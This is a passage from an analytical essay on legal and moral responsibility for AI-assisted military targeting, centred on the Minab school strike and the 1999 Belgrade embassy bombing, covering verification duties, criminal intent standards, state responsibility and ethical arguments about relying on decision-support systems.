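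The term "indiscriminate attack" fits a single mistaken strike less well. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, early investigations indicate that the school was the direct object of a precision strike. This suggests that the relevant rule is Article 52(1), which forbids directing attacks at civilian objects. Woodcock and Dorsey nevertheless place such a strike under the ban on indiscriminate attacks. They argue that choosing targets with information *known* to be outdated is reckless disregard for civilians, not a genuine accident.

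### Proportionality based on a wrong estimate

Proportionality depends on the harm a commander expected before the attack, so the number of people killed does not decide whether the attack was lawful. A commander who had good reason to think a building was empty may have complied with the rule even if a family was inside. Just Security applies this to Minab, where an officer who took the school for an unoccupied military building could have concluded that the risk to civilians was minimal. The officer would have reasoned correctly from a false premise, so the legal question becomes whether the attackers took adequate precautions when they estimated the harm.

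Dorsey fears that software will reduce proportionality to arithmetic. Armed forces already use casualty estimates, blast-radius calculations and cutoff values, which set how many expected civilian deaths a commander may accept without higher approval. A number from bad data looks as exact as one from good data. An Israeli soldier described a phone-counting formula that could show 20 per cent of residents remaining when 80 per cent were still there. In a block with 50 residents, a commander would then expect 10 people where there were 40. If the cutoff were 15, the strike would need no higher approval.

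A commander who saw only the estimate might have acted reasonably, but that is harder to say of whoever approved the formula, because its flaws were foreseeable.

Bad data can also lead a commander to weigh civilian harm against a military advantage that does not exist. If the man whom the software marked as a fighter is a teacher, killing him brings no military advantage to weigh against the deaths of his neighbours. A cautious estimate of civilian harm cannot correct this error, because it includes the neighbours but leaves out the teacher, who is still classed as the target.

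### Training labels and unfamiliar conditions

Gbele argues on Völkerrechtsblog that the duty to verify covers the reliability of the AI system as well as the individual target, because a commander who receives the name of a rescue worker wrongly marked as a fighter can rarely examine the training labels. This extension is sensible, since the people who build and test the system may be able to find a labelling error that nobody could detect from a single name.

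The check need not take long either. In the earlier example, the training data included 200 rescue workers. If an investigator spent an hour on each, the check would take 200 hours. That is about 26 seconds per person on a list of 27,800, slightly more than the 20 seconds one officer said he spent on each name from Lavender. Such a check would be feasible under Wolf's test in almost any campaign that leaves time to train a model.

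Once an army learns that its labels treated rescue workers as fighters, it has reason to doubt every mark the model puts on someone who behaves like a rescue worker. It has to either find out what these people do before attacking them or correct the model. The Protocol also gives civil defence workers special protection, so Article 57 requires attackers to check for that status too. If the army deliberately counted such workers as fighters, better data would not fix the mistake, which would lie in its legal definition of a fighter.

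When a model is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on, the choice of verification method is what matters. IHL does not forbid an armed force to use a weak model to decide where analysts should look. The danger is that people treat the model's output as verification. Planners who know that a model was trained on data from a different sensor or landscape have reason to doubt its output, however high its confidence score.

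Military users can often test a model quickly. On 20 local images with known answers, a model that did as badly as the program in the US Air Force test would get about five right, while its stated confidence would lead users to expect 18, so even this small trial would expose the problem. At the start of a war there may be no local images with known answers, but the legal standard stays the same. Analysts would then have to examine each target themselves or find other sources that confirm it. If nobody told the commander about the model's training, the commander may have acted reasonably, in which case the failure lies with those who fielded the system without a proper review.

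### Human Rights Watch's argument about Minab

The most detailed legal debate concerns the outdated record at Minab. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), a statement issued after the first press reports of the American investigation's findings, argues that the strike violated the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school. Sarah Yager, the organisation's Washington director, said that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Customary law required the United States to do everything feasible to verify the target, and Human Rights Watch argues that the reported use of old data shows it did not.

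The organisation also argues that the laws of war prohibit indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective, and says it had seen no evidence of such an objective in or near the school grounds. It adds that even if the missiles were meant for a legitimate target nearby, the attack would have been unlawful if the expected harm to civilians was disproportionate.

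Lawfare reports that American officials have replied that the United States would not "deliberately target" a school. The argument about verification does not allege such an intention. Intent matters for war crimes, but an army can breach Article 57 simply by failing to check a target.

There is strong evidence that a check was feasible. The building did not move, it had been separate from the base for about a decade, and journalists recognised it as a school from public sources. Just Security finds the use of such old data "difficult to reconcile" with the duty to do everything feasible. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required the agency to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said that analysts repeatedly warned that records had gone unreviewed for years, and that the leadership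 considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

Under a five-year schedule, the agency would have reviewed the entry at least once between 2016 and the strike, and under a three-year schedule, at least three times. Those reviews might not have corrected the error, since earlier reviews of the building reportedly left the entry unchanged.

Human Rights Watch's argument about indiscriminate attack is weaker than its argument about verification. Just Security treats the neighbouring naval base as a lawful target, and an earlier Human Rights Watch statement (2026) left open how far Iran was using the compound for military purposes. But this does little to weaken the argument about the school, because a wall separated the school from the compound and a munition struck the school directly.

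Iran also had duties. Article 58 requires the defending side to protect civilians under its control against the dangers of military operations, and Boothby considers the school's location so close to the base an apparently clear breach. Under Article 51(8), however, one side's violations do not release the other from its duty to take precautions. The school's proximity to the base was, if anything, a reason for the attacker to check exactly where the base ended.

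The operators may also have had a chance to stop the attack after it began. Just Security writes that three missiles hit in succession, though accounts of the number differ, and that the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first. If the operators could see the result of the first strike, they had to reconsider before the next. If the missiles were programmed to arrive together or without any reassessment, investigators would have to ask whether a pause was feasible.

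The best defence for individual officers is that they believed the record. Under American practice, an attack is acceptable if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful, and Boothby insists that investigators judge planners by the information available to them at the time. A military lawyer who reviewed the target would probably have seen the same classification as everyone else. But "available" includes what the planners could have obtained, so Boothby wants investigators to ask which sources they did not consult, and why. An officer who received a list of "verified" targets on the morning of the attack may have had a reasonable belief. If commanders bypassed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, as CNN's sources allege, they would find it much harder to claim that their belief was reasonable.

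## Legal responsibility when the information was wrong

The officers who planned the strike on the school in Minab apparently believed that it was a military building. Whether this belief protects them, their commanders or their government depends on rules that lawyers trace to a 1948 trial.

### The Rendulic rule

In late 1944, as the German general Lothar Rendulic retreated through northern Norway, his troops burned down homes across the counties of Finnmark and Troms and forced the inhabitants to leave. At his trial before an American tribunal in Nuremberg, he argued that he had expected a Soviet advance. It never came, but the judges considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and acquitted him of this charge, though they convicted him of others.

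The Rendulic rule holds that a court must judge a military decision by the information reasonably available when the commander made it. The tribunal that set out the rule gave almost no legal basis for it, but states have since adopted it and it is now well established, according to the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). The article summarises a book by historians, lawyers and ethicists.

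The historians found that Rendulic probably never thought it necessary to destroy the whole region. That plan came from Josef Terboven, who ran the German occupation, and Hitler approved it. The prosecutors did not ask Rendulic why he had destroyed everything when the threat varied from place to place, and the judges largely took his word for what he had believed. If a commander claims to have trusted a database, a court would also have to find out whether he did.

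### Whether an honest mistake is enough

Under IHL, a mistake has to be both honest and reasonable. The Lieber Institute article adds that attackers who fail to check the accuracy of available information act "unreasonably and in bad faith". The charge of bad faith goes too far, because a careless officer can be sincere.

Criminal law is less settled. Under Article 32(1) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The article doesn't mention whether the mistake must be reasonable. If a crime requires knowledge that the target is civilian, an officer who sincerely mistakes a school for a barracks lacks that knowledge, however carelessly he read the file. *The Rendulic Rule and the Law of Aerial Warfare* notes that lawyers dispute the point, and cites the English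 case of Morgan, in which the court accepted an honest mistake as a defence even if it was unreasonable.

The Lieber Institute article argues that the ICC should require mistakes to be reasonable. This would deter the reckless use of faulty information and exclude wilful blindness (deliberately avoiding the facts). That is a good argument for amending Article 32, but a strained reading of its present text. The amendment may not be needed to exclude wilful blindness, since a commander who skips a check because he suspects what it would show isn't honestly mistaken. Reasonableness also matters as evidence, since judges will find it harder to accept that an officer sincerely held an absurd belief.

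### When trust in a system is reasonable

Commanders who order a long-range strike can't inspect the target themselves, so they have to trust an analyst, a database or a program. Whether that trust is reasonable depends largely on what they know about that source's errors.

In an earlier example, a system was right 94 per cent of the time overall but only 20 per cent of the time on unfamiliar sites such as flour depots with covered trucks. A commander who knows only the overall figure may reasonably trust the system about a flour depot, in which case the fault lies with whoever withheld the lower figure. A commander who knows both figures does not have that excuse, and one who never asked for an error rate is also in a weak position, because asking takes very little time.

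Warnings can change the legal position even more. Just Security's *In Response to the Letter by International Law Experts*, written by former senior law-of-war advisers to the US Army, answers a letter in which more than 100 experts called the Minab strike a likely violation of IHL. The advisers object that the letter gives no reason why the planners or the commander should have distrusted their intelligence. Anyone accusing them of a crime should give such a reason, but it isn't needed to allege only a failure to verify, since attackers must check a target even if they have no doubts about it. The advisers accept that there might be a viable case for recklessness if someone ignored alerts.

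If a platform flags 900 of 1,000 records as old, a single flag is weak evidence that a particular barracks has become a school. But a commander who sees 900 flags knows that the list as a whole needs checking, and can't claim that an error in it was unexpected.

Lack of time is a better excuse for a drone crew than for the headquarters that set the schedule. The crew can rarely examine the data behind a target. The Lieber Institute article suggests that whether the crew's belief about a target is objectively reasonable may depend on how people higher up the chain of command identified it.

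Planners may also be at fault for how they set up the software. According to Marta Bo of the Asser Institute, targeting platforms let planners choose the datasets, and they have functions that flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that failing to configure the platforms properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. It isn't publicly known which of these functions US Central Command's staff had in February 2026.

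### Intent and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision says otherwise. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's appeals judges interpreted this awareness requirement as virtual certainty. A commander who thinks only that a building might be a school doesn't meet that standard.

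The knowledge requirement is hard to apply to systems with known error rates. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 strikes from a list that he knows to be 90 per cent precise. Each strike has a 10 per cent chance of targeting a civilian, which is far below virtual certainty. Over the whole campaign, however, it is virtually certain that many targets will be civilians, probably about 100. Prosecutors usually charge particular attacks, which would favour the commander. If they could treat the campaign as a single act, it would be much harder for him to deny knowledge, though he could still say that he meant to hit only fighters. Article 30 does not settle whether knowledge should be assessed for each attack or for the campaign as a whole.

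The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a wider test to Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo while they shelled and sniped at its residents. Additional Protocol I makes it a crime to attack civilians "wilfully", and in 2003 the trial judges held that a person who attacks civilians recklessly acts wilfully. They defined recklessness as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it, and held that ordinary negligence was not enough. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) traces the test through the tribunal's later Strugar and Perišić cases.

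The table applies these standards to a commander who destroys the flour warehouse from the earlier examples.

| The commander's state of mind | Intent under Article 30 | "Wilful" under Galić | Breach of the duty to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that it held flour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knew that the record might well be wrong, and skipped an easy check | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Had no doubts, and skipped an easy check | No | Probably not | Yes |
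| Had no doubts after every feasible check | No | No | No |

The second row matters most for AI decision-support systems, because users often know in general terms that a system makes mistakes. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, supports the wider reading and points out that international inquiries have repeatedly relied on recklessness. But the judges could infer Galić's state of mind from the months his men spent firing into a besieged city, while a single strike based on a bad record provides much less evidence of state of mind.

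The American military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. After US forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, their investigators found that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict. Kumar reports that the investigators did not call this a war crime, a label they said was typically reserved for intentional acts. Boothby likewise thinks that the Minab strike would be the war crime of attacking civilians or civilian objects only if the attackers intended to hit them and had the required knowledge.

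Bo accepts that a failure to take precautions isn't a war crime in itself, but argues that a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would be hard to argue that those responsible neither intended an unlawful attack nor consciously accepted the risk of one. Her argument about risk is plausible, especially if commanders bypassed alerts, but her argument about intent is much weaker because the leaked accounts describe people who thought they were attacking a naval base.

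### Command responsibility

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander can also be liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution. "Should have known" is a lower standard than Article 30 sets for the person who commits the crime.

Command responsibility is of limited use when the data was faulty, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. If an analyst honestly believed a stale record, there is no crime for the commander to answer for, however badly the headquarters was run. The rule would fit better if analysts knowingly passed civilians off as fighters to fill a quota and their commander heard about it and did nothing.

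Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, thinks the people who set targeting policy are more exposed to prosecution than those who carried it out. A commander could face prosecution if he knew or should have known that his policies would lead to deadly violations of international humanitarian law. A subordinate who "pushed the button" would be liable only if he knew the orders were unlawful or if they were manifestly unlawful. But the violation must also be a crime. Rona, who helped draft the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, says the drafters deliberately left out failure to take precautions because they thought the standard too vague for criminal punishment.

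### The state's responsibility

A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, even if no individual is found guilty. The acts of its armed forces are attributable to it. If an analyst, a database manager and a targeting officer each made a small mistake that no criminal court would punish, their state could still owe reparation for the result. The state can't avoid this by blaming the software, because its own forces chose to rely on it.

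States also can't plead mistake as a general excuse. *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, from CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre linked to NATO, explains that the recognised excuses don't depend on fault or error. A state that responds to a cyberattack by retaliating against the wrong country therefore does so at its own risk.

This reasoning only partly applies to targeting. A state that hit the flour warehouse after every feasible check has met its duty to verify, but lawyers disagree about whether it has still breached the separate ban on attacking civilian objects. The Lieber Institute article summarises the view that a commander's reasonable mistake does not violate IHL, which would leave the workers' families with no claim under it. On a stricter view, the state would have to compensate them even though nobody was to blame. This would put the cost of bad data on the party that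 can improve the data, but governments have little reason to accept it.

A state that has broken the laws of war owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. Kumar notes that the Pentagon has instead made *ex gratia* payments, without admitting wrongdoing, and has disciplined personnel in only a few cases.

### Developers and data suppliers

The people who build a system are harder to hold responsible than those who use it. Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, which normally excludes a programmer or a labelling contractor. The ICC can try only individuals, not companies. An engineer might in theory be an accomplice, but the Rome Statute's rule on aiding a crime requires that the help be given for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A labeller who carelessly marked rescue workers as fighters years before a war had no such purpose, and there may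 be no crime to assist if the person using the system believed the label.

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) considers how a state may violate international law when developing these weapons as well as when using them. The same approach makes sense for decision support. A government that buys a model without testing it can be responsible for that choice even if the supplier is not held liable.

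Civil lawsuits against suppliers face obstacles too. American law largely shields a contractor from claims over a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives a company a reason to disclose that its model's training data included no snow, but not to look for dangers it doesn't yet know about.

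Rona contrasts military AI with self-driving cars, whose makers answer to regulators, courts and customers. He fears that without such pressure, armed forces will favour AI that errs towards marking things as targets. Philosophers call the moral side of this problem a "responsibility gap".

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The bombing of the Chinese embassy on 7 May 1999 shows how the law has treated a chain of errors that did not involve AI. The fullest official account is *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999), a statement an American diplomat delivered to the Chinese government. He said outdated maps were only part of the cause.

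The CIA wanted to propose the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency as a target. It had the street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but not the coordinates that a guided bomb needs. An officer therefore estimated the location with a method soldiers use to find their way on the ground. He took buildings with known addresses about a mile away, drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way along both streets. As a result, he mistook the Chinese embassy for the headquarters, which was about 300 metres away.

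Several databases could have exposed the mistake, but all of them still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. American diplomats had visited the new building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases. The list of places not to bomb had the same error as the target database because the two were not compiled independently. If two databases each miss 10 per cent of such moves, both will miss about 1 per cent if they are independent, but 10 per cent if one copies the other.

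The later reviews also missed the error. Staff at the US military's European headquarters checked the coordinates on the target sheet against a database that already contained them, so the check could not reveal the mistake. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one and tried to tell his colleagues, but missed phone calls and poor follow-up kept his doubts from reaching senior commanders. A bomber crew then accurately dropped five bombs on the coordinates they had been given.

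In 2000, the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) recommended against a criminal investigation. It held that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to blame senior leaders who had received wrong information from another agency. That reasoning does not cover the CIA officials who supplied the information. By Pickering's account they were careless, but nothing in it suggests they knew they might be choosing an embassy, so their conduct would probably not have met even the later Galić test.

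The committee relied mostly on public documents, interviewed nobody who had directed the campaign or flown in it, and received only general answers from NATO to its specific questions. Its recommendation therefore gives only weak support to the idea that bad intelligence always excuses a commander. The prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, told the Institute for War and Peace Reporting that she needed evidence that could stand up in court beyond reasonable doubt.

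The consequences were administrative and financial. According to the committee's report, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and the United States agreed to pay China $28 million, with another $4.5 million for the injured and the families of the dead.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

In September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reached a much harsher conclusion about Minab, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the United States struck the school while "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission called the failure to verify the target "beyond mere negligence" and concluded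 that the United States had acted "wilfully", by which it meant recklessly. The Galić judges adopted the same wider reading of "wilful".

According to Ynetnews, the mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not verified it sufficiently. American officials gave the press a different explanation, an outdated database entry, although both could be true.

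There are good reasons to treat Minab more severely than Belgrade. In the Belgrade case, the embassy's new location was missing from every database the planners checked, satellite images showed no flags or markings, and doubts about the target never reached senior commanders. In the Minab case, satellite images of the school showed a playground, and an American analyst had reportedly noticed the change at the site in 2019. CNN's sources also say that commanders involved in the strike bypassed repeated alerts about old intelligence.

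A criminal court would still need more than the mission found. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the finding concerns "the US", which can't stand trial for a crime. The relevant knowledge may also have been divided among several people. The analyst in 2019 knew that the site had changed but planned no strike, while the commanders in 2026 may have known that many records were old without knowing anything about this one. Their combined knowledge makes the government look reckless, but a prosecutor has to show that at least one person was aware of the risk and accepted it.

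The commanders' general knowledge of the risk might be enough to establish recklessness under the Galić test. In the earlier example of ageing records, about 96 of 1,000 entries were wrong after ten years. Someone who knew of a risk that large, had time to recheck the sites and chose not to would have a weak defence. The Pentagon's unpublished report may describe what the commanders knew about the age and reliability of their records.

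### Which courts could hear a case

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission called on the United States to compensate the victims and on all parties to ensure independent investigations, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

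The ICC currently has no jurisdiction over Minab because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could accept its jurisdiction by a special declaration, but that might also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, and the same mission accuses them of crimes against humanity against protesters. The UN Security Council could refer the case, but the United States could veto the referral. The court's judges have treated crimes committed in Gaza as within its jurisdiction because Palestine is a member, though Israel disputes that jurisdiction. Strikes based on Lavender could therefore come before the ICC, but prosecutors would have to meet the strict standard of Article 30.

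American courts could try American officers, but lawyers disagree about the charge. The military's criminal code lists no war crimes as such. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) suggests Article 92 of that code, which punishes neglect of duty and requires no intent to hit a school. The federal War Crimes Act carries heavier penalties. The former Army advisers doubt that a reckless attack falls within it. Rona argues that it does, because the Act incorporates a 1907 rule requiring attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare certain buildings. That rule names buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity but not schools, so his argument depends on a generous reading. He sees no prospect of a prosecution under the present administration, but a later administration could still bring charges because the Act sets no time limit for war crimes that caused death.

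Other countries can try foreigners for some war crimes committed abroad, if their laws allow it and they can take the suspect into custody. Iran could try American officers for crimes on its own territory, though it has none in custody.

A claim against the United States itself would belong in the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case only if both states consent. Iran sued there over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, and the two governments settled in 1996. One of the treaties Iran relied on in that case ended in 2019, so Iran would now need another basis for jurisdiction or American agreement to the case.

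## Moral arguments for and against relying on the systems

IHL neither requires commanders to use AI decision-support systems nor forbids it, so whether they should rely on them is largely a moral question.

### The argument from accuracy

Supporters expect these systems to make operations more accurate and to improve compliance with IHL, as Assaad and Dorsey (2025) note in *Designing Lawful Military AI*. The moral case for relying on them has three premises:

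1. People who choose targets make mistakes, and some of these kill civilians.
2. With a good system, they would make fewer mistakes.
3. Fewer mistakes would mean fewer dead civilians.

If all three are true, more people die when commanders refuse to use the system. Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023) express this conclusion in their title, *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that commanders who turn down a more precise system to keep a clear conscience "accept foreseeable and avoidable harm". The system only has to do less harm than people would. If people would hit ten civilian buildings in a campaign and the system would hit five, the system is better, even if no person would have made its five mistakes.

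The first premise is secure. People bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without any AI, and fear, fatigue and anger make human judgement worse.

The second premise depends on error rates for both methods under the same conditions. Where training data is scarce, test data usually is too, so nobody knows the system's error rate. Filler gives the example of a system trained in cities that reliably flags certain behaviour as hostile, although the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life in the countryside. He thinks it is unethical to use a system in a setting where people cannot reliably understand it. His argument for using AI therefore applies only where somebody has tested the system, which may exclude the first weeks of a war. Armies often don't know their analysts' error rate either, so a lack of test data does not show that people would do better. But without error rates, nobody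 can say that refusing to use the system leads to more deaths.

Even a system with a lower error rate than a human analyst can let more mistakes through, because it repeats its errors. Suppose two analysts must agree before a strike, and each misjudges 10 per cent of civilian sites, independently of the other. They will both be wrong about only 1 per cent of the sites. A model that misjudges 5 per cent is better than either analyst, but running it again on the same data gives the same answers, so 5 per cent get through. The model would help most as an additional check. If it and one analyst had to agree, and their errors were independent, only 0.5 per cent would get through. This benefit shrinks if the analyst defers to the model. An advantage of repeated errors is that developers who find the flaw can correct it everywhere at once.

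The third premise fails if greater precision leads to many more strikes, as Ben Daniel warns. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose that 10 per cent of the analysts' targets and 1 per cent of the system's are actually civilian, and that the army attacks them all. The analysts' list leads to 10 wrong strikes and the system's to about 183. To do no more harm than the analysts, the system could be wrong only once in 1,825 strikes.

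A supporter can reply that the other 18,000 strikes hit real targets and might end the war sooner. That is possible, but it is a claim about military strategy that needs its own evidence. The army could also use the more accurate system to choose just 100 targets and expect one wrong strike instead of ten. The argument from accuracy therefore works best for a system that an army has tested under local conditions and does not use to attack more targets.

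### Deferring to the machine

Some critics object to how people make decisions when they rely on a machine, whatever its error rate. Jovchevski and colleagues define deference as treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. They accept that this can be rational if a system far outperforms people at a task that people cannot check, but they object when operators follow a recommendation despite having seen evidence against it.

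An officer who sees sacks of flour in a warehouse has a reason that bears directly on whether to attack it. The software's past accuracy bears on that decision only indirectly, as a reason to trust the software. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who make life-and-death decisions owe those affected a justification based on direct reasons. If the officer can say only that the system has been reliable in the past, there was little point in having a person make the decision. They even suggest that a death caused by deferring to the system in this way is morally more troubling than the same death caused by a fully autonomous system. This may be a fair criticism of the officer, but it is a poor reason to prefer the autonomous system, because then no one would have considered the flour at all.

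A supporter of the software could answer that the people in the warehouse care more about surviving than about how the officer reasons. If officers who override the system make more mistakes than those who follow it, insisting on their own judgement gets people killed. This argument is good when the system's record covers similar cases. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but follows an AI's high-risk rating because the AI is usually accurate. The officer knows that the AI's data contains too few people with irregular income like this applicant's, so its general record is weak evidence about this case. The same problem applies to a targeting officer who knows that the training data contained no flour depots.

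In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that the moral value of human control lies in the freedom *not* to shoot when the law allows it. They retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which he had an enemy soldier in his sights but did not fire, partly because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran. An autonomous weapon removes this choice at the moment of attack. Decision support does not, they argue, because a soldier who feels pressed to follow a recommendation can still refuse. Armies have always put soldiers under pressure, and courts still hold them responsible for what they do.

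Orwell decided not to shoot an enemy soldier partly because he could see the man holding up his trousers as he ran. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name and a score learns nothing about the man that might prompt mercy, so the officer can still refuse but will want to far less often.

### The responsibility gap and the moral buffer

A responsibility gap arises when people have done serious harm but nobody seems to deserve the blame. In the earlier example of the mislabelled rescue workers, the labellers followed their instructions, the developers saw a test result of 95 per cent, the analyst trusted the test and the commander trusted the analyst. Each has at least a partial excuse. Dobos and colleagues report that pessimists fear soldiers will take less care the more they can blame their tools.

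Filler replies that any gap in responsibility results from how institutions choose to assign it. A US Navy captain loses her command even if she was asleep when her crew negligently caused a collision, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. Software may make it easier to hold people to account, since it can record the information it used and the options it rejected, which people can forget.

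The comparison with the captain shows that an armed force can always name someone who must answer for a strike, but not that this person deserves blame. A commander who had no way of learning about the bad labels may have to resign. That gives successors a reason to ask about labels, but the rescue workers' families may still feel that the wrong person was punished. Filler also warns that senior leaders can plead ignorance and let their subordinates take the blame.

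An operator who is formally responsible for a decision may not feel responsible for it. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that software can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between people and the consequences of their actions. She criticises a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She also gives a medical example, APACHE, which hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only as an aid, but after many accurate predictions, staff may come to feel that the computer decided to switch off life support.

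Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s as evidence that distance affects people's willingness to cause harm. In them, an authority told people to give someone what they believed were painful electric shocks. By her account, 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent refused when the victim was out of sight. The experiments did not test software, and a screen can also make people feel closer to a target. Filler points to research showing that drone crews who watch their targets in high definition for long periods often feel closely involved and suffer as a result. A list of names and scores probably creates more distance than hours of video.

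In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how decision support affects people's sense of responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten emergencies. An AI let each participant choose from six, four, two or one action, and in the last emergency every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible for a crash than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one option did not hold the AI's developer more responsible than the others did, so they did not shift the responsibility to the developer.

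The participants may have been right to feel less responsible, because they could only accept or reject the one action offered, and rejecting it would not have saved the drone. An analyst reviewing a proposed target has a real alternative, because rejecting the target spares the building. These results suggest that a simple choice between approving and rejecting need not weaken the analyst's sense of responsibility, unless the army makes rejection so difficult that it no longer feels like an option.

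### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral judgement is a skill that people develop through practice and can lose without it. According to Dobos and colleagues, the skill requires officers to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it, reach a judgement and act on it. If software repeatedly does the first steps for them, they may get worse at all four. Dobos and colleagues add that soldiers would carry this weakness into civilian life.

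Flawed data makes this problem more serious. Officers most need their own judgement in situations the system's training data doesn't cover. By then they may have spent months approving good recommendations and had little practice questioning them. Jovchevski and colleagues note that organisations can make this worse by demanding a long justification from anyone who overrides the software.

Deskilling is not inevitable, though. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators because real ones are rare, and officers could practise difficult targeting cases the same way. Software that takes over clerical work could also give officers more time for moral questions, unless commanders use that time to process more targets. Researchers have documented the loss of technical skills in aviation and medicine, but the claim that soldiers lose moral judgement in the same way is still largely conjecture.

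### Who bears the errors

A system can reduce the total number of errors and still be much worse for some people. Suppose analysts wrongly mark 9,800 of 980,000 civilians as fighters, and every civilian faces the same 1 per cent risk. A new system wrongly marks only 4,900, but because of bad labels these include 1,500 of the territory's 2,000 rescue workers.

| | Analysts | New system |
|---|---|---|
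| Civilians wrongly marked | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| Risk for a rescue worker | 1% | 75% |
| Risk for any other civilian | 1% | 0.35% |

The new system is clearly better according to the argument from accuracy. Civilians who didn't know whether they would be rescue workers might agree, since the system would halve their risk. But rescue workers know who they are, and they can fairly object that the system would put most of them on a target list to make everyone else safer. The people they would have rescued would suffer too.

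Human analysts have prejudices as well, so their errors are rarely spread evenly. Returning to the analysts would also wrongly mark 4,900 more people, which is a great deal of added harm to accept for the sake of equality. An army that knew about the problem could do better by leaving anyone who looks like a rescue worker to the analysts, who would wrongly mark about 20 of them, and using the system for everyone else. The total wrongly marked would then fall to about 3,420, fewer than with either method alone. To do this, the army needs separate error rates for each group, and these are hardest to measure for groups that the data barely covers.

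### Restraint when every strike is lawful

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue against mass target production on grounds that would hold even if the data were flawless and every strike lawful. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and strike every target. Software that produces 50 targets a day largely removes that last limit, so an army can destroy far more without breaking any rule. Shereshevsky considers the danger greatest where hostility between the two sides has already weakened the other reasons for restraint.

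Decision support can leave soldiers free to refuse, as *Programmed to Obey* argues, and still let an army find thousands of targets it would otherwise have spared for lack of time. The unnamed officers' account of Lavender fits this argument, because permission to bomb junior militants at home would have had much less effect without a quick way to identify them.

It is harder to show that software causes the additional destruction. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without it. Air forces destroyed whole cities in the Second World War without such software. Shany and Shereshevsky also mention other possible causes of the civilian deaths in Gaza, including vengeance, loose interpretations of the law and the presence of militants among civilians.

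Shereshevsky and Shany explore one remedy, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that lawyers would have to define a high-value target. The defending side might also place more of its fighters among civilians, since a strike there would be more likely to exceed the threshold.

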